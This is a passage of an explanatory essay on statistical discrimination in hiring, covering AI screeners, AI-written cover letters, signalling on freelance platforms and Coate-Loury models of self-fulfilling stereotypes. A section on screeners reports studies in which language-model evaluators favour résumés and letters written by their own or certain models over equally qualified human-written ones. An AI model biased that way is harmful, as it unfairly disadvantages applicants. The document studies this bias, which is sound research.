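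When an employer ignores group at first, the pay gap between groups can widen as it learns about individual workers. Suppose two groups of equal size average 100 and 90 on the skills that matter, perhaps because the second attended worse schools. The employer starts by expecting 95 from everyone, so average pay is equal. Once it has learned enough to give individual evidence a weight of 0.8, average pay differs by 8 points. An employer that used the group averages from the start would pay the groups 10 points apart on average throughout, but the pay gap between equally able members of the two groups would shrink as it learned.

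The result suggests that employers may not always use group information that would help them. But it concerns the pay of people who already had jobs. Unequal pay for the same job is easier to notice than an unanswered application, so employers could pay workers equally and still discriminate in hiring. A widening pay gap could also come from unequal training and promotion rather than from employers learning about workers' skills.

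An employer also learns nothing from an applicant it never hires. Braun and colleagues describe a later audit by Bohren and co-authors in which inexperienced Black applicants received fewer callbacks. This gave them less chance to gain experience and widened the hiring gap later. In that case, employers get better information mainly about the people who passed the first screening.

### From one signal to a new screener

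The credit-check bans suggest that dropping a variable from an AI screener because one group scores lower on it could hurt that group, if the remaining variables describe its members poorly. Besides comparing average scores, the vendor needs to know how well each variable predicts performance within each group, which requires outcome data on enough people from both.

The ban-the-box audit's findings probably apply less to a screener trained on accurate records. If such a screener had to predict who had a conviction, it would learn that a GED was a better predictor than race. It would treat Black and White applicants more alike than the store managers did, but it would give lower scores to applicants with a GED, whom the managers had treated like everyone else. A prompted language model has no such records to correct its predictions, so if its training text exaggerates the link between race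 and crime, it could repeat the managers' mistake.

Studies of job tests and drug tests suggest that cheap evidence about individuals can leave a group no worse off, or much better off if employers had underestimated it. An AI screener can supply such evidence by scoring a work sample from every applicant. But the résumé audit suggests that this may help only in work whose requirements someone can verify. A numerical rating of "leadership potential" may be as subjective as a manager's impression, even though it looks as objective as a typing score.

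Unlike these studies of employers, the mortgage research by Fuster and colleagues covers a change in how lenders interpret evidence they already had. Slides by co-author Goldsmith-Pinkham (2021), in *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*, report that applying the new prediction method to the same data widened the spread of interest rates within groups. The standard deviation rose from 0.37 to 0.46 percentage points among Black borrowers and from 0.30 to 0.36 among White non-Hispanic borrowers.

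An employer that adopts an AI screener usually changes both the evidence it has about applicants and how it assesses that evidence. It may add an assessment game, stop having recruiters read résumés, and replace their rules of thumb with weights estimated from thousands of past applications, while applicants' use of AI makes their cover letters less informative. Comparing the employer's callback gap before and after the change would combine all these effects. To separate them, the employer could score the same applicants with the old and new methods, first on the old evidence alone and then with the new evidence added.

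## When applicants use AI to write applications

Employers can learn something from a cover letter partly because it takes effort to write. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 account, people who suit a job find it easier or more worthwhile to produce an impressive application, so such an application is evidence of a suitable applicant even if the job involves no writing. A language model can now tailor a letter to any job in seconds. If suitable and unsuitable applicants both send these letters, employers can no longer use them to tell the applicants apart.

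Under Phelps's formula, an employer who loses a signal puts more weight on the group average. Suppose again that groups A and B average 100 and 90, each with a productivity variance of 100, and that the employer sees a letter and a work history, each with a noise variance of 100. Two applicants from different groups with the same scores on both get estimates 3.3 points apart. If letters become uninformative, the gap grows to 5. For applicants with no work history, it grows from 5 to 10, which is the whole difference between the group averages.

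This assumes that the employer finds nothing to replace the letter. The employer could instead look more closely at work history, choose applicants based on price, or pay for a better test.

### Freelancers' letters before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a platform where workers apply with a short letter and a price. The data cover 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored letters from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they engaged with the job post. A letter nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

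Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by about $26, when the average bid was just under $150. From March 2024 onward, the same improvement was equivalent to a cut of about $15. The letters' scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted good work. Hired workers with higher-scoring letters had been more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating before ChatGPT, but not afterward.

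The likely explanation is effort. Before ChatGPT, workers spent about a minute and a half, on average, reading a job post and applying, and those who spent longer wrote better letters and did better work. Time spent still predicted good work after ChatGPT, but employers can't observe it and can no longer reliably infer it from letters. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

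*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the launch of that tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared changes in those workers' letters with changes in other workers' letters. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between the letter and the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously sent generic letters gained the most from access to it, which narrowed the differences between applicants.

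After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from employers) weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. For letters written without the tool, the link with callbacks weakened by 36%. Some of those letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers probably also gave less weight to tailoring by workers who wrote their own. Employers who had recently hired on the platform discounted tailoring more than others did.

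The tool may not be responsible for the whole decline, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier. Either product makes tailoring easy, so this matters little for the value of letters in general. Employers adjusted within weeks, but a screener trained on applications from before ChatGPT would keep rewarding tailored letters until someone retrained it.

### What employers used instead

Employers in Cui and colleagues' data relied more on work history. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews on the platform, became 22% stronger. The share of jobs filled, the share completed and the wages paid did not clearly change in the following months. Work history may have made up for much of the lost information, but few employers elsewhere can see an applicant's reviews from every previous client.

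Galdin and Silbert found less reassuring results when they modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation, country and the other characteristics in the model explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers had little other information about it. More able workers also tended to require higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when employers chose more on price. The simulation is more extreme than what happened on the platform, where employers still gave letters some weight.

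It also provides the closest thing in these studies to an estimate of group effects:

| Workers | Simulated change in hiring rate without letters |
|---|---|
| From English-speaking countries | +4.5% |
| From South Asia | −2.5% |
| Never hired on the platform before | −6.7% |
| Highest reputation group | +2.2% |

Low expectations of South Asian workers' ability probably don't explain the difference between countries, even though it looks like statistical discrimination. Galdin and Silbert report twelve comparisons of average ability between workers who had similar reputations and applied about equally soon. In nine of them, South Asian workers had a higher estimated average than workers from English-speaking countries. An employer relying on those averages would usually have had a reason to favor the South Asian workers.

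The model also includes an employer preference for or against each group, unrelated to ability, which was mostly less favorable to South Asian workers. This preference could reflect prejudice, time zones or ease of communication. A strong letter may have helped the best South Asian workers overcome it. If so, losing a signal can hurt a group even when employers expect its members to be as able as others.

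### Telling experts from non-experts

AI writing tools can make applications more or less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of an application as the sum of the applicant's effort, expertise, boost from AI, and noise. The effect on accuracy depends largely on whether experts or novices get the bigger boost. Suppose an expert's letter would score 80 without AI and a novice's 60. If AI adds 5 points for the expert and 20 for the novice, the difference shrinks from 20 points to 5. If the boosts are reversed, it grows to 35.

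In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues had 343 people write pitches as job applicants or entrepreneurs. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Then 801 evaluators with relevant experience, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT reduced the evaluators' accuracy by 4% to 9%. It also raised the average amount evaluators would pay for a further check, such as a background investigation, from $37.27 to $39.37.

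The size of the loss depends on the measure. The 9% figure comes from the logarithm of the squared error. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. Half the pitches came from experts, so an evaluator who always answered "50%" would have had an average squared error of 0.25. The real evaluators distinguished experts slightly better than chance, but they were so overconfident that their average squared error was above 0.25 with or without ChatGPT. The experiment's evidence that people learn little from such pitches is therefore at least as strong as its evidence that AI makes the problem worse.

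ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate when they judged writers from non-English-speaking countries, because it helped expert writers more than non-experts. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts know the English terms of their field well enough to guide the tool, even if their general English is weak. This is the reverse of Aigner and Cain's case, in which a group's signals are noisier. If weak English had been hiding these writers' ability, AI writing could give employers less reason to judge them by where they come from.

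### Which requirements are worth keeping

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask what an employer should require once applicants have these tools. In their model, the employer can see credentials and work history. To learn about other qualities, it can ask for what they call reports, such as cover letters or take-home assignments. Applicants can exaggerate in a report, at a cost of

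$$c\left(\frac{\text{report} - \text{true quality}}{\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the applicant's skill at producing impressive material cheaply. Getting the job is worth 1 to everyone.

If the cost is the square of the fraction, for example, an applicant will exaggerate by up to $\theta$ to get the job, so the highest report they would submit is their true quality plus $\theta$. Suppose true quality has a variance of 100 among people with the same credentials, and $\theta$ is independent of it. If $\theta$ also has a variance of 100, half the variation in these highest reports comes from true quality. If $\theta$ has a variance of 900, only a tenth does. In this model, the damage comes from applicants being unequally good at using the tools. If AI let everyone exaggerate by the same extra amount, the employer could raise its standard by that amount and still select the same people.

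Qian and Yu prove that as this inequality grows, the best hiring rule approaches one that uses only credentials and work history. They call this "strategic feature collapse", and it holds however complicated a rule the employer adopts. They recommend that, until then, the employer accept applicants with the strongest credentials without asking for a report, and let some applicants it would otherwise reject qualify by submitting a demanding one. Requiring a letter from everyone can waste applicants' time without changing who gets hired, and an employer that cares only about whom it hires has no reason to drop the requirement.

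The result assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill with AI tools is unrelated to true quality. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants more. Their model also leaves out demographic groups, which hiring on credentials alone would affect. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that leaving features out of an evaluation can give an employer a reason to consider group membership again.

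An employer could replace the letter instead. Qian and Yu describe a model by Ashlagi and co-authors in which employers turn away inexperienced applicants as letters become less informative. In the model, a fairly cheap extra assessment restores those applicants' chances. Such an assessment will help only if applicants can't have AI complete it for them.

### Screeners that prefer AI-written text

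When a language model reads the applications, the applicant's choice of writing tool can directly affect the result. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several models write their own versions. Most models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Models were less consistent in preferring their own text to another model's. Telling the screener to ignore who or what had written a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%.

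Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, compared applicants who all use AI. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored them from 1 to 10. The letters that did worst came from two small models that anyone can run on a laptop for free. When the screener was given only the letter, the average score ranged from 0.45 points above the screener's usual score to 0.53 below it, depending on which model wrote the letter.

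Adding the candidate's CV reduced the largest advantage to 0.12 points. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates judged on their CVs alone differed by about 2.25 points. Small differences can still matter near a cutoff. In the worst combination of models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter.

Unequal access to these tools could create a new difference in selection rates between groups. Suppose that groups A and B are equally qualified, and that 70% of A and 50% of B use the screener's own model to write their résumés while everyone else writes their own. Suppose also that the model's users are 60% more likely to make the shortlist, the top of Xu and colleagues' range. B's selection rate would be about 92% of A's, well above the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact. If 90% of A and 30% of B used the model,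 it would be about 77%, below the threshold.

These shares are invented, and neither study measured how access differs by race or sex. Pagan and colleagues use the laptop models to represent applicants without a paid subscription, but many of them would probably use a free online chatbot instead. The resulting gap also wouldn't be statistical discrimination, because the screener would reward a writing style without inferring anything from group membership. Giving everyone the same tool would remove the gap, while more evidence about applicants' abilities might only reduce it.

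### Has discrimination by race or sex increased?

None of the studies cited here measures whether AI-written applications have increased discrimination by race or sex. The claim that they have is still an inference from theory. The bans on credit checks and questions about criminal records support it indirectly, because they also took information away from employers.

Theory also leaves open whether AI-written letters would hurt or help a particular group. If employers have less other evidence about the group, for example because its members have shorter work histories, its strong applicants should lose the most when letters stop being informative. But if employers had been misreading the group's letters, or marking them down for imperfect English, the group could gain when letters stop counting.

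A platform such as Freelancer.com could check its own records for the effect by comparing callback gaps between groups before and after the AI tool's launch, among workers with similar reputations and prices. If employers did start relying more on group averages, the gaps should have grown most among newcomers, who have no reviews for employers to consult instead of the letter.

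## How workers respond to being judged by group

People deciding whether to take a course or learn a programming language will consider whether employers are likely to reward it. If members of a group expect rejection whatever they do, fewer of them will train, so employers' low expectations of the group can be self-fulfilling.

### Arrow's self-fulfilling beliefs

Arrow proposed this explanation of group differences in 1973. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe a model in which firms have skilled and unskilled jobs and must pay to find out whether a worker has the skill. Competition leaves firms with no profit, so the cost of checking comes out of skilled workers' wages:

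$$\text{skilled wage} = \text{output of a skilled worker} - \frac{\text{cost of one check}}{\text{share of the group that is skilled}}$$

The rarer a skill is in a group, the more people a firm has to check to find one skilled worker. Suppose a skilled worker produces output worth 100, each check costs 10, and the firm deducts its checking costs from the wage. A skilled worker then earns 87.5 in a group where 80% have the skill and 50 in a group where 20% do. The lower wage gives members of the second group less reason to acquire the skill, so the share who have it can stay at 20% even if they could learn it as easily as anyone else.

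If a check costs 1 instead of 10, the two wages are 98.75 and 95. Cheaper evidence about individuals therefore removes most of the difference in reward before anyone's skills change.

### Two identical groups, two outcomes

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed Arrow's idea into a model closer to screening. Before meeting an employer, workers decide whether to train. Everyone in a given job earns the same, but employers decide who gets the good jobs based on each worker's group and an imperfect test result.

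The following numbers are invented. Qualified applicants pass the test 90% of the time and unqualified ones pass 30% of the time. A good hire gains the employer as much as a bad hire loses. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is qualified. Of everyone in the group, $0.9p$ are qualified and pass, while $0.3(1-p)$ are unqualified and pass. Hiring those who pass is worthwhile only if the good hires at least match the bad ones:

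$$0.9p \ge 0.3(1-p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p \ge 0.25$$

Now consider the applicants. The job is worth 1 to each of them. In both groups, 5% train regardless of their prospects, and the others have training costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the employer hires everyone who passes, training raises an applicant's chance of getting the job from 30% to 90%, a gain worth 0.6. Everyone whose cost is below 0.6 trains, so the qualified share is

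$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.62$$

If the employer hires nobody from the group, training gains an applicant nothing, and the qualified share is 5%.

Both outcomes can last because the employer's decision is right in each case. When 62% of a group is qualified, 83% of those who pass are qualified and the employer is right to hire them, but when 5% is qualified, only about 14% of those who pass are, and the employer is right to reject them. If groups A and B are identical but employers start out believing that at least a quarter of A is qualified and less than a quarter of B is, A settles at 62% qualified and B at 5%.

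This is accurate statistical discrimination, since employers' beliefs about both groups are correct. But the difference exists only because employers act on it, and Coate and Loury point out that it is a mistake to attribute it to inherent limitations of group B. Onuchic calls such outcomes an inefficient coordination failure. Employers also lose, because they make about 56 good hires and 11 bad ones for every 100 applicants from A and could do equally well with B.

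No single employer can fix this in the model. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one employer's change of policy hardly affects whether they train. That employer would just end up hiring mostly unqualified people.

Workers and employers may be able to get around the problem in ways the model leaves out. A trained applicant from B could offer to work for a trial period on terms that would suit only someone qualified, such as paying a deposit that they lose if they can't do the job, though few people looking for entry-level work could afford the deposit.

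### What a better test does

Suppose a new screener passes 99% of qualified applicants and 1% of unqualified ones. The employer's condition becomes $0.99p \ge 0.01(1-p)$, so the employer will hire applicants who pass if at least 1% of their group is qualified. The 5% of B who train regardless are now enough. Of the B applicants who pass, 84% are qualified, so the employer starts hiring them. Training then raises an applicant's chance of getting the job from 1% to 99%, and the qualified share of B rises to $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.98$, or about 98%, which eliminates the bad outcome.

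The table compares this test with weaker ones.

| Qualified who pass | Unqualified who pass | Qualified share the employer needs | Share who train if the employer hires those who pass | Can a group be stuck at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 33.5% | Yes, and both groups end up there |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 62% | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 81% | Yes |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 98% | No |

A moderate improvement in screening makes the inequality worse. When the share of unqualified applicants who pass falls from 30% to 10%, the qualified share of group A rises from 62% to 81%, but group B's stays at 5%. The employer now needs 10% of a group to be qualified, and B is still below that. The gap closes only once the requirement falls to 5% or less.

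The top row shows what could happen if AI writing tools let many more unqualified applicants pass. Training would then raise the chance of a job by only 30 percentage points, so too few people would train to justify hiring those who pass. Group A would lose the good outcome too, leaving both groups equal at 5%.

Better evidence can also affect training gradually. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers choose how much to invest in their skills and employers pay them according to Phelps's formula. A worker whose productivity rises by 1 point earns only $w$ points more on average, where $w$ is the weight on the test score. Investment is therefore proportional to $w$. In the earlier example of a test that is noisier for one group, the weights were 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so A's members would invest twice as much. Groups that start out equally able then differ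 in average productivity. Phelps's formula alone could not produce this difference.

### When the escape fails

A screener with 99% accuracy helps B only if the employer believes that at least 1% of B is qualified. Suppose the employer once hired ten people from B who had passed the old test. Each had about a 14% chance of being qualified, so there is a 23% chance that none of them was. If none was, a screener that estimates B's qualified share from those records alone will put it at zero and treat every pass by a member of B as an error, however accurate the new test is.

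This is the same problem of learning from too few hires, except that here the mistake also discourages people from training. A few trial hires would quickly reveal the mistake, since 84% of group B members who pass the new test are qualified.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, proved a result that shows how much the starting point matters. They considered an employer that repeatedly retrains its screener while workers respond to each new version. Suppose some rule misjudges at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the qualified and of the unqualified, and the qualified share starts at $s$ or more. Under certain conditions on training costs, at least as many people eventually train as would do so if they faced a perfect screener and the job were worth

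$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

of its real value. With an error rate of 1% and a starting share of 10%, this is 90% of the job's value. With a starting share of 2%, it is only 50%, and at 1% the guarantee disappears.

The escape also fails if the screener can't detect the new skill. Perhaps members of B train at colleges that seldom appear in the employer's records, so the screener often misses their skill. If only 50% of B's qualified applicants pass, compared with 30% of its unqualified ones, the employer will hire those who pass only if at least 37.5% of B is qualified. But training now raises the chance of a job by only 20 percentage points, so no more than 24% train. B then can't reach the good outcome, even if employers start out optimistic. A work sample that measures the skill directly might make it possible again.

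Applicants must also know that the rules have changed. If members of B still expect rejection, most of them won't train, and the employer will find only the 5% who would have trained anyway. An employer using the 99% test will hire those people, and others can learn from their success, but an employer using a weaker test would conclude that its low opinion of B had been correct.

### One screener for two different groups

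Coate and Loury assumed that training affects everyone's test results in the same way. Liu and colleagues dropped that assumption, so in their model the same skill can look different in applications from different groups. Recommendation letters, for example, may describe equally competent men and women in different terms.

In one of their cases, each group has a hiring rule that judges its members without error, but no single rule does this for both groups. Suppose A's rule misjudges 20% of B's qualified applicants and 20% of its unqualified ones, and B's rule makes the same errors on A. The job is worth 0.8, and training costs in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under A's rule, training guarantees members of A the job, so 80% of them train. For members of B, training raises the chance of getting the job only from 20% to 80%, so 48% of them train.

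If a good hire gains the employer more than a bad one loses, retraining the screener keeps A's rule in place, because the employer's priority is finding qualified people and A has more of them. If the employer had started with B's rule, B would have stayed ahead in the same way. A compromise that misjudges 10% of each group would lead 64% of each to train, but any small difference between the groups would push the employer back toward one extreme. If a bad hire costs more than a good one gains, the screener's rule keeps changing. Each retraining favors the group with fewer qualified members, more of that group then train, and the next retraining favors the other group.

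Using a separate rule for each group solves the problem in this case, and 80% of each group trains. However, Liu and colleagues find that separate rules can hurt a group that starts with few qualified members if no rule is close to perfect. In the example with the 90% and 30% pass rates, judging B separately keeps B at 5%, while an employer that couldn't tell the groups apart would hire everyone who passes, provided A made up at least about 35% of its applicants.

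Reducing the cost of training works more reliably in their models, and raises the disadvantaged group's qualified share whether or not a perfect rule exists. In the worked example, a payment of 0.25 to each member of B who trains would raise B's qualified share to about 29%, even if employers still hired no one from B. Employers would then have a reason to hire those who pass, and the payments could eventually stop. Coate and Loury ruled out such payments because they had in mind effort that is hard to observe, such as how hard someone studies at school.

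### Which fairness rule preserves the incentive

A screener could apply the same standard to both groups by requiring either the same predicted probability of being qualified or the same test result. In the worked example, an applicant who passes the test has an 83% chance of being qualified if they come from group A and a 14% chance if they come from group B. A common probability cutoff of 50% therefore rejects everyone from B and removes their reason to train. Hiring everyone who passes gives both groups the same error rates and the same reward for training.

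Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, proved a general version of this for criminal justice. In their model, people decide whether to commit a crime, and an adjudicator who sees imperfect evidence wants to minimize crime. The groups may differ in their legal alternatives, such as job opportunities. The rule that minimizes crime gives both groups the same false positive and false negative rates, while a common cutoff on the probability of guilt generally leads to more crime. Individuals can't control their group's average, so judging people by it distorts the reward for behaving well, even though it may improve the adjudicator's guess about a person. Jung and colleagues note that the choice could instead be whether to acquire skills.

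The result depends on the adjudicator's aim. An employer that wants the best hires from today's applicants has no reason to follow this rule. Under it, the employer would initially make about 4 or 5 good hires and 28 or 29 bad ones for every 100 applicants from B. It would recover the loss only if workers in B responded by training and the employer benefited. The result also assumes the evidence is equally informative about both groups. Without that assumption, Jung and colleagues find that equal error rates are best only in some cases.

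Employers that take workers' responses into account may choose a policy that leads more workers to gain skills, even without a fairness rule. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) compares these employers with ones that only react to the current workforce. In Coate and Loury's model, under some conditions, more workers became skilled and the forward-looking employers earned more. In simulations of a richer labor market, however, these employers left workers worse off overall, and differences between groups could remain. A vendor whose screener served much of the market would have more influence over workers' decisions than any single employer.

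### Ratings that treat everyone alike

Discrimination can also sustain itself without any change in workers' skills. Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, a preliminary draft, modeled a platform where buyers choose sellers, such as freelancers, by rating and group. Sellers in both groups switch between high and low quality at the same rate, $\delta$. Each seller has a good or bad rating. If the rating is wrong, a transaction corrects it with probability $\alpha$, whichever group the seller belongs to. The chance that a seller with a good rating really is high quality is

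$$1 - \frac{\delta}{2\delta + \psi\alpha}$$

where $\psi$ is how often buyers hire such sellers. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If buyers hire well-rated sellers from group 1 at a rate of 2 per month and those from group 2 at a rate of 0.4, the chance is 92% for group 1 and 75% for group 2. Frequent hiring exposes group 1's low-quality sellers sooner, so its good ratings are more trustworthy. This gives buyers a reason to keep preferring group 1.

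The effect doesn't occur among badly rated sellers. If buyers hire more badly rated sellers from one group, the good ones soon get better ratings, and those left with bad ratings look worse. Buyers then become less interested in hiring those who are left, and the difference between the groups disappears.

The discriminatory outcome exists when buyers and sellers can find each other easily and ratings are neither too accurate nor too inaccurate. Che and colleagues conclude that as online markets improve, discrimination could appear where none existed before. An audit of the rating software would find nothing wrong, because the software treats both groups identically. The platform would have to examine who gets hired, and perhaps send some work to well-rated sellers whom buyers overlook.

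Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which early discrimination corrects itself if employers learn mainly from workers' successes. If employers learn mainly from failures, two workers who start out almost equal can have very different careers.

### Can quotas break the cycle?

Coate and Loury asked whether a temporary quota could end self-fulfilling discrimination. The quota they considered requires employers to give good jobs to both groups at the same rate. In some cases, it permanently removes the difference in employers' beliefs about the groups. In others, employers meet the quota by lowering their standard for the disadvantaged group so far that its members have less reason to train.

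Their example uses a test with three results. Only qualified people can pass, only unqualified people can fail, and either can get an unclear result. The numbers here are invented. Qualified workers pass half the time and get an unclear result half the time. Unqualified workers fail 80% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. The job is worth 1 to a worker, workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an employer loses five times as much on an unqualified hire as it gains on a qualified one. Employers accept unclear results from group A, so 80% of its members train. They reject unclear results from group B, so 50% of its members train. Both policies are profitable, because accepting unclear results pays only if at least two-thirds of a group is qualified.

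Employers hire 84% of A, and the quota requires the same rate for B. If B makes up only 5% of workers, hiring more of its members costs employers less than turning away people from A. Hiring the members of B with unclear results brings the group's hiring rate to only 60%, so employers must also hire 60% of those who fail. An untrained member of B now has a 68% chance of getting the job. Training raises that chance by only 32 points, so only 32% of B train. Employers then have to hire more of the people who fail, and B's qualified share eventually settles at 20%.

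Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The quota has lowered B's qualified share from 50% to 20%, and if the government removed it, employers would go back to rejecting B applicants with unclear results. Coate and Loury find that quotas are more likely to worsen employers' view of a group when the test is highly accurate. More accurate screeners could therefore make this side effect more likely, even though they make self-fulfilling discrimination less likely to arise.

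In the earlier example with 90% and 30% pass rates, a quota works. Employers hire 67% of A, so they must hire everyone from B who passes and about half of those who fail, again assuming that B is a small minority. Training then raises a B applicant's chance of a job by 29 points, and 33% of B trains, which is more than the 25% employers need. If the government then ended the quota, employers would keep hiring those who pass, and the share of B that trains would rise to 62%. The quota helps because B's members previously had no chance of a job, so even a weak reward for training is an improvement.

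Coate and Loury generally favor bonuses for disadvantaged workers who get good jobs, because these reward training without lowering the standard. But they point out that a bonus gives people no reason to train if they expect no chance of getting the job. When employers never hire from a group, a quota may be the only one of these policies that can work.

Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, are more optimistic about temporary quotas. In their model, a rule of equal representation applies only to entry-level jobs. Afterward, employers choose freely based on workers' performance records, so workers hired under the quota still have a reason to perform well. Each success also improves the group's reputation, which lowers the cost of training for its later members. The groups eventually reach equal outcomes without the rule. Hu and Chen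 assume that ability is distributed identically in both groups and that a better reputation lowers the cost of training. These conditions might not hold for a real quota.

The result also depends on how markets set pay. In Coate and Loury's model, A loses nothing if B's members train, because neither group's choices affect the other. Moro and Norman (2004) let employers compete on wages and assumed that production needs both skilled and unskilled workers. When more of A becomes skilled, skilled work pays less relative to unskilled work, which weakens B's reason to train. The groups can then specialize in different jobs, which benefits the dominant group. Fang and Moro report that a quota in such a market can lower the pay of the workers it is meant to help.

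### Do people behave this way?

The models show that expected discrimination could discourage people from training, but they don't measure how strongly real workers respond. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) reports a laboratory test of the model's predictions about quotas. The good outcome, in which a quota ends the stereotype, was easy to reproduce. But when the theory predicted a patronizing equilibrium, participants invested more than predicted. *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) is the published version.

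Carlin and colleagues attribute the extra investment to a certainty effect, the tendency to value a guaranteed outcome more than its expected payoff justifies. In Coate and Loury's three-result example, training guarantees a member of B the job once employers accept unclear results. No course can guarantee a job in a real labor market, so the participants' behavior may understate the danger of a patronizing quota. The experiment also concerns how people respond to a quota, which is a separate question from whether expecting rejection stops them from training.

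Somerstep and colleagues say that relatively few studies apply models like Coate and Loury's to real data. In one of the two they mention, Altonji and Pierret used data on young men's pay to test how employers learn about workers, not whether workers train less when they expect discrimination. Liu and colleagues cite research on families who moved to better neighborhoods as support for subsidizing opportunity. That research is evidence about whether disadvantaged people benefit from better resources, but a family's move changes much more than how employers will judge its children.

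Preferential policies may have backfired in Malaysia. According to Fang and Moro, the wage gap between Malays and Chinese was narrowing before 1970, when the government introduced wide-ranging preferences for Malays, including privileged access to well-paid public-sector jobs. The gap then seems to have widened. This is consistent with the warning that preferences can weaken the incentive to train, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the preferences from other changes in the economy, and a wage gap doesn't show whether Malays trained less.

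## When many employers use the same screener

An applicant whom one employer misjudges can apply to another. This offers some protection against prejudice, false beliefs and statistical discrimination, but only if employers judge people differently. Employers are less likely to differ in their judgments when many of them rely on the same or very similar screeners, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

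### How much human employers differ

The best evidence on differences between employers comes from the audit of Fortune 500 firms mentioned earlier. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies, applying for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each. Each company's jobs were in different counties, so the researchers could measure the habits of the whole company rather than one manager. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered that rate by 2.1 percentage points on average, slightly more than the figure Gao and colleagues cite for the same experiment.

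The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. A rejected applicant therefore had a reasonable chance of finding an employer who would treat them better. Becker thought workers could avoid much of the harm from prejudiced employers for the same reason. But Kline and colleagues could not rule out that all 108 companies favored White names at least slightly, and applicants rarely know which companies to avoid.

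Some of these companies probably already used screening software, but Kline and colleagues think the algorithms are unlikely to have caused the differences, because the gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites. They also found much smaller racial gaps at companies with more centralized hiring, where callbacks came from the same phone numbers. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that many separate decision-makers are always fairer than one.

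### Ten decisions or one

Suppose each of ten employers rejects 40% of applicants, and that one employer's decision tells you nothing about the next one's. The chance that all ten reject the same person is

$$0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$$

or about 1 in 9,500. If all ten use the same screener with the same cutoff and the same information, they are really making one decision ten times, and the chance is 40%. When every employer a person applies to rejects them, researchers call it systemic rejection.

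Sharing a screener also changes how much harm a given amount of discrimination does. Suppose two of the ten employers reject everyone from group B, while the other eight reject 40% of each group. On average, employers reject 52% of applications from B and 40% of those from A. But someone from B who applies to all ten has only a 0.07% chance of being rejected by all of them, because eight employers treat both groups equally. If all ten shared a screener with the same average rejection rates, it would reject 52% of B and 40% of A from all ten jobs.

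Rejections can also fall repeatedly on the same people when employers share nothing. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer independently rejects 20% of the strong ones and 60% of the weak ones. The average rejection rate is still 40%, but about 0.3% of applicants are now rejected by all ten employers, nearly 30 times as many as before. Almost all of these applicants are weak. A high rate of systemic rejection may therefore mean that employers share a mistake, or only that they can all recognize a weak application.

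### When better software leads to worse hires

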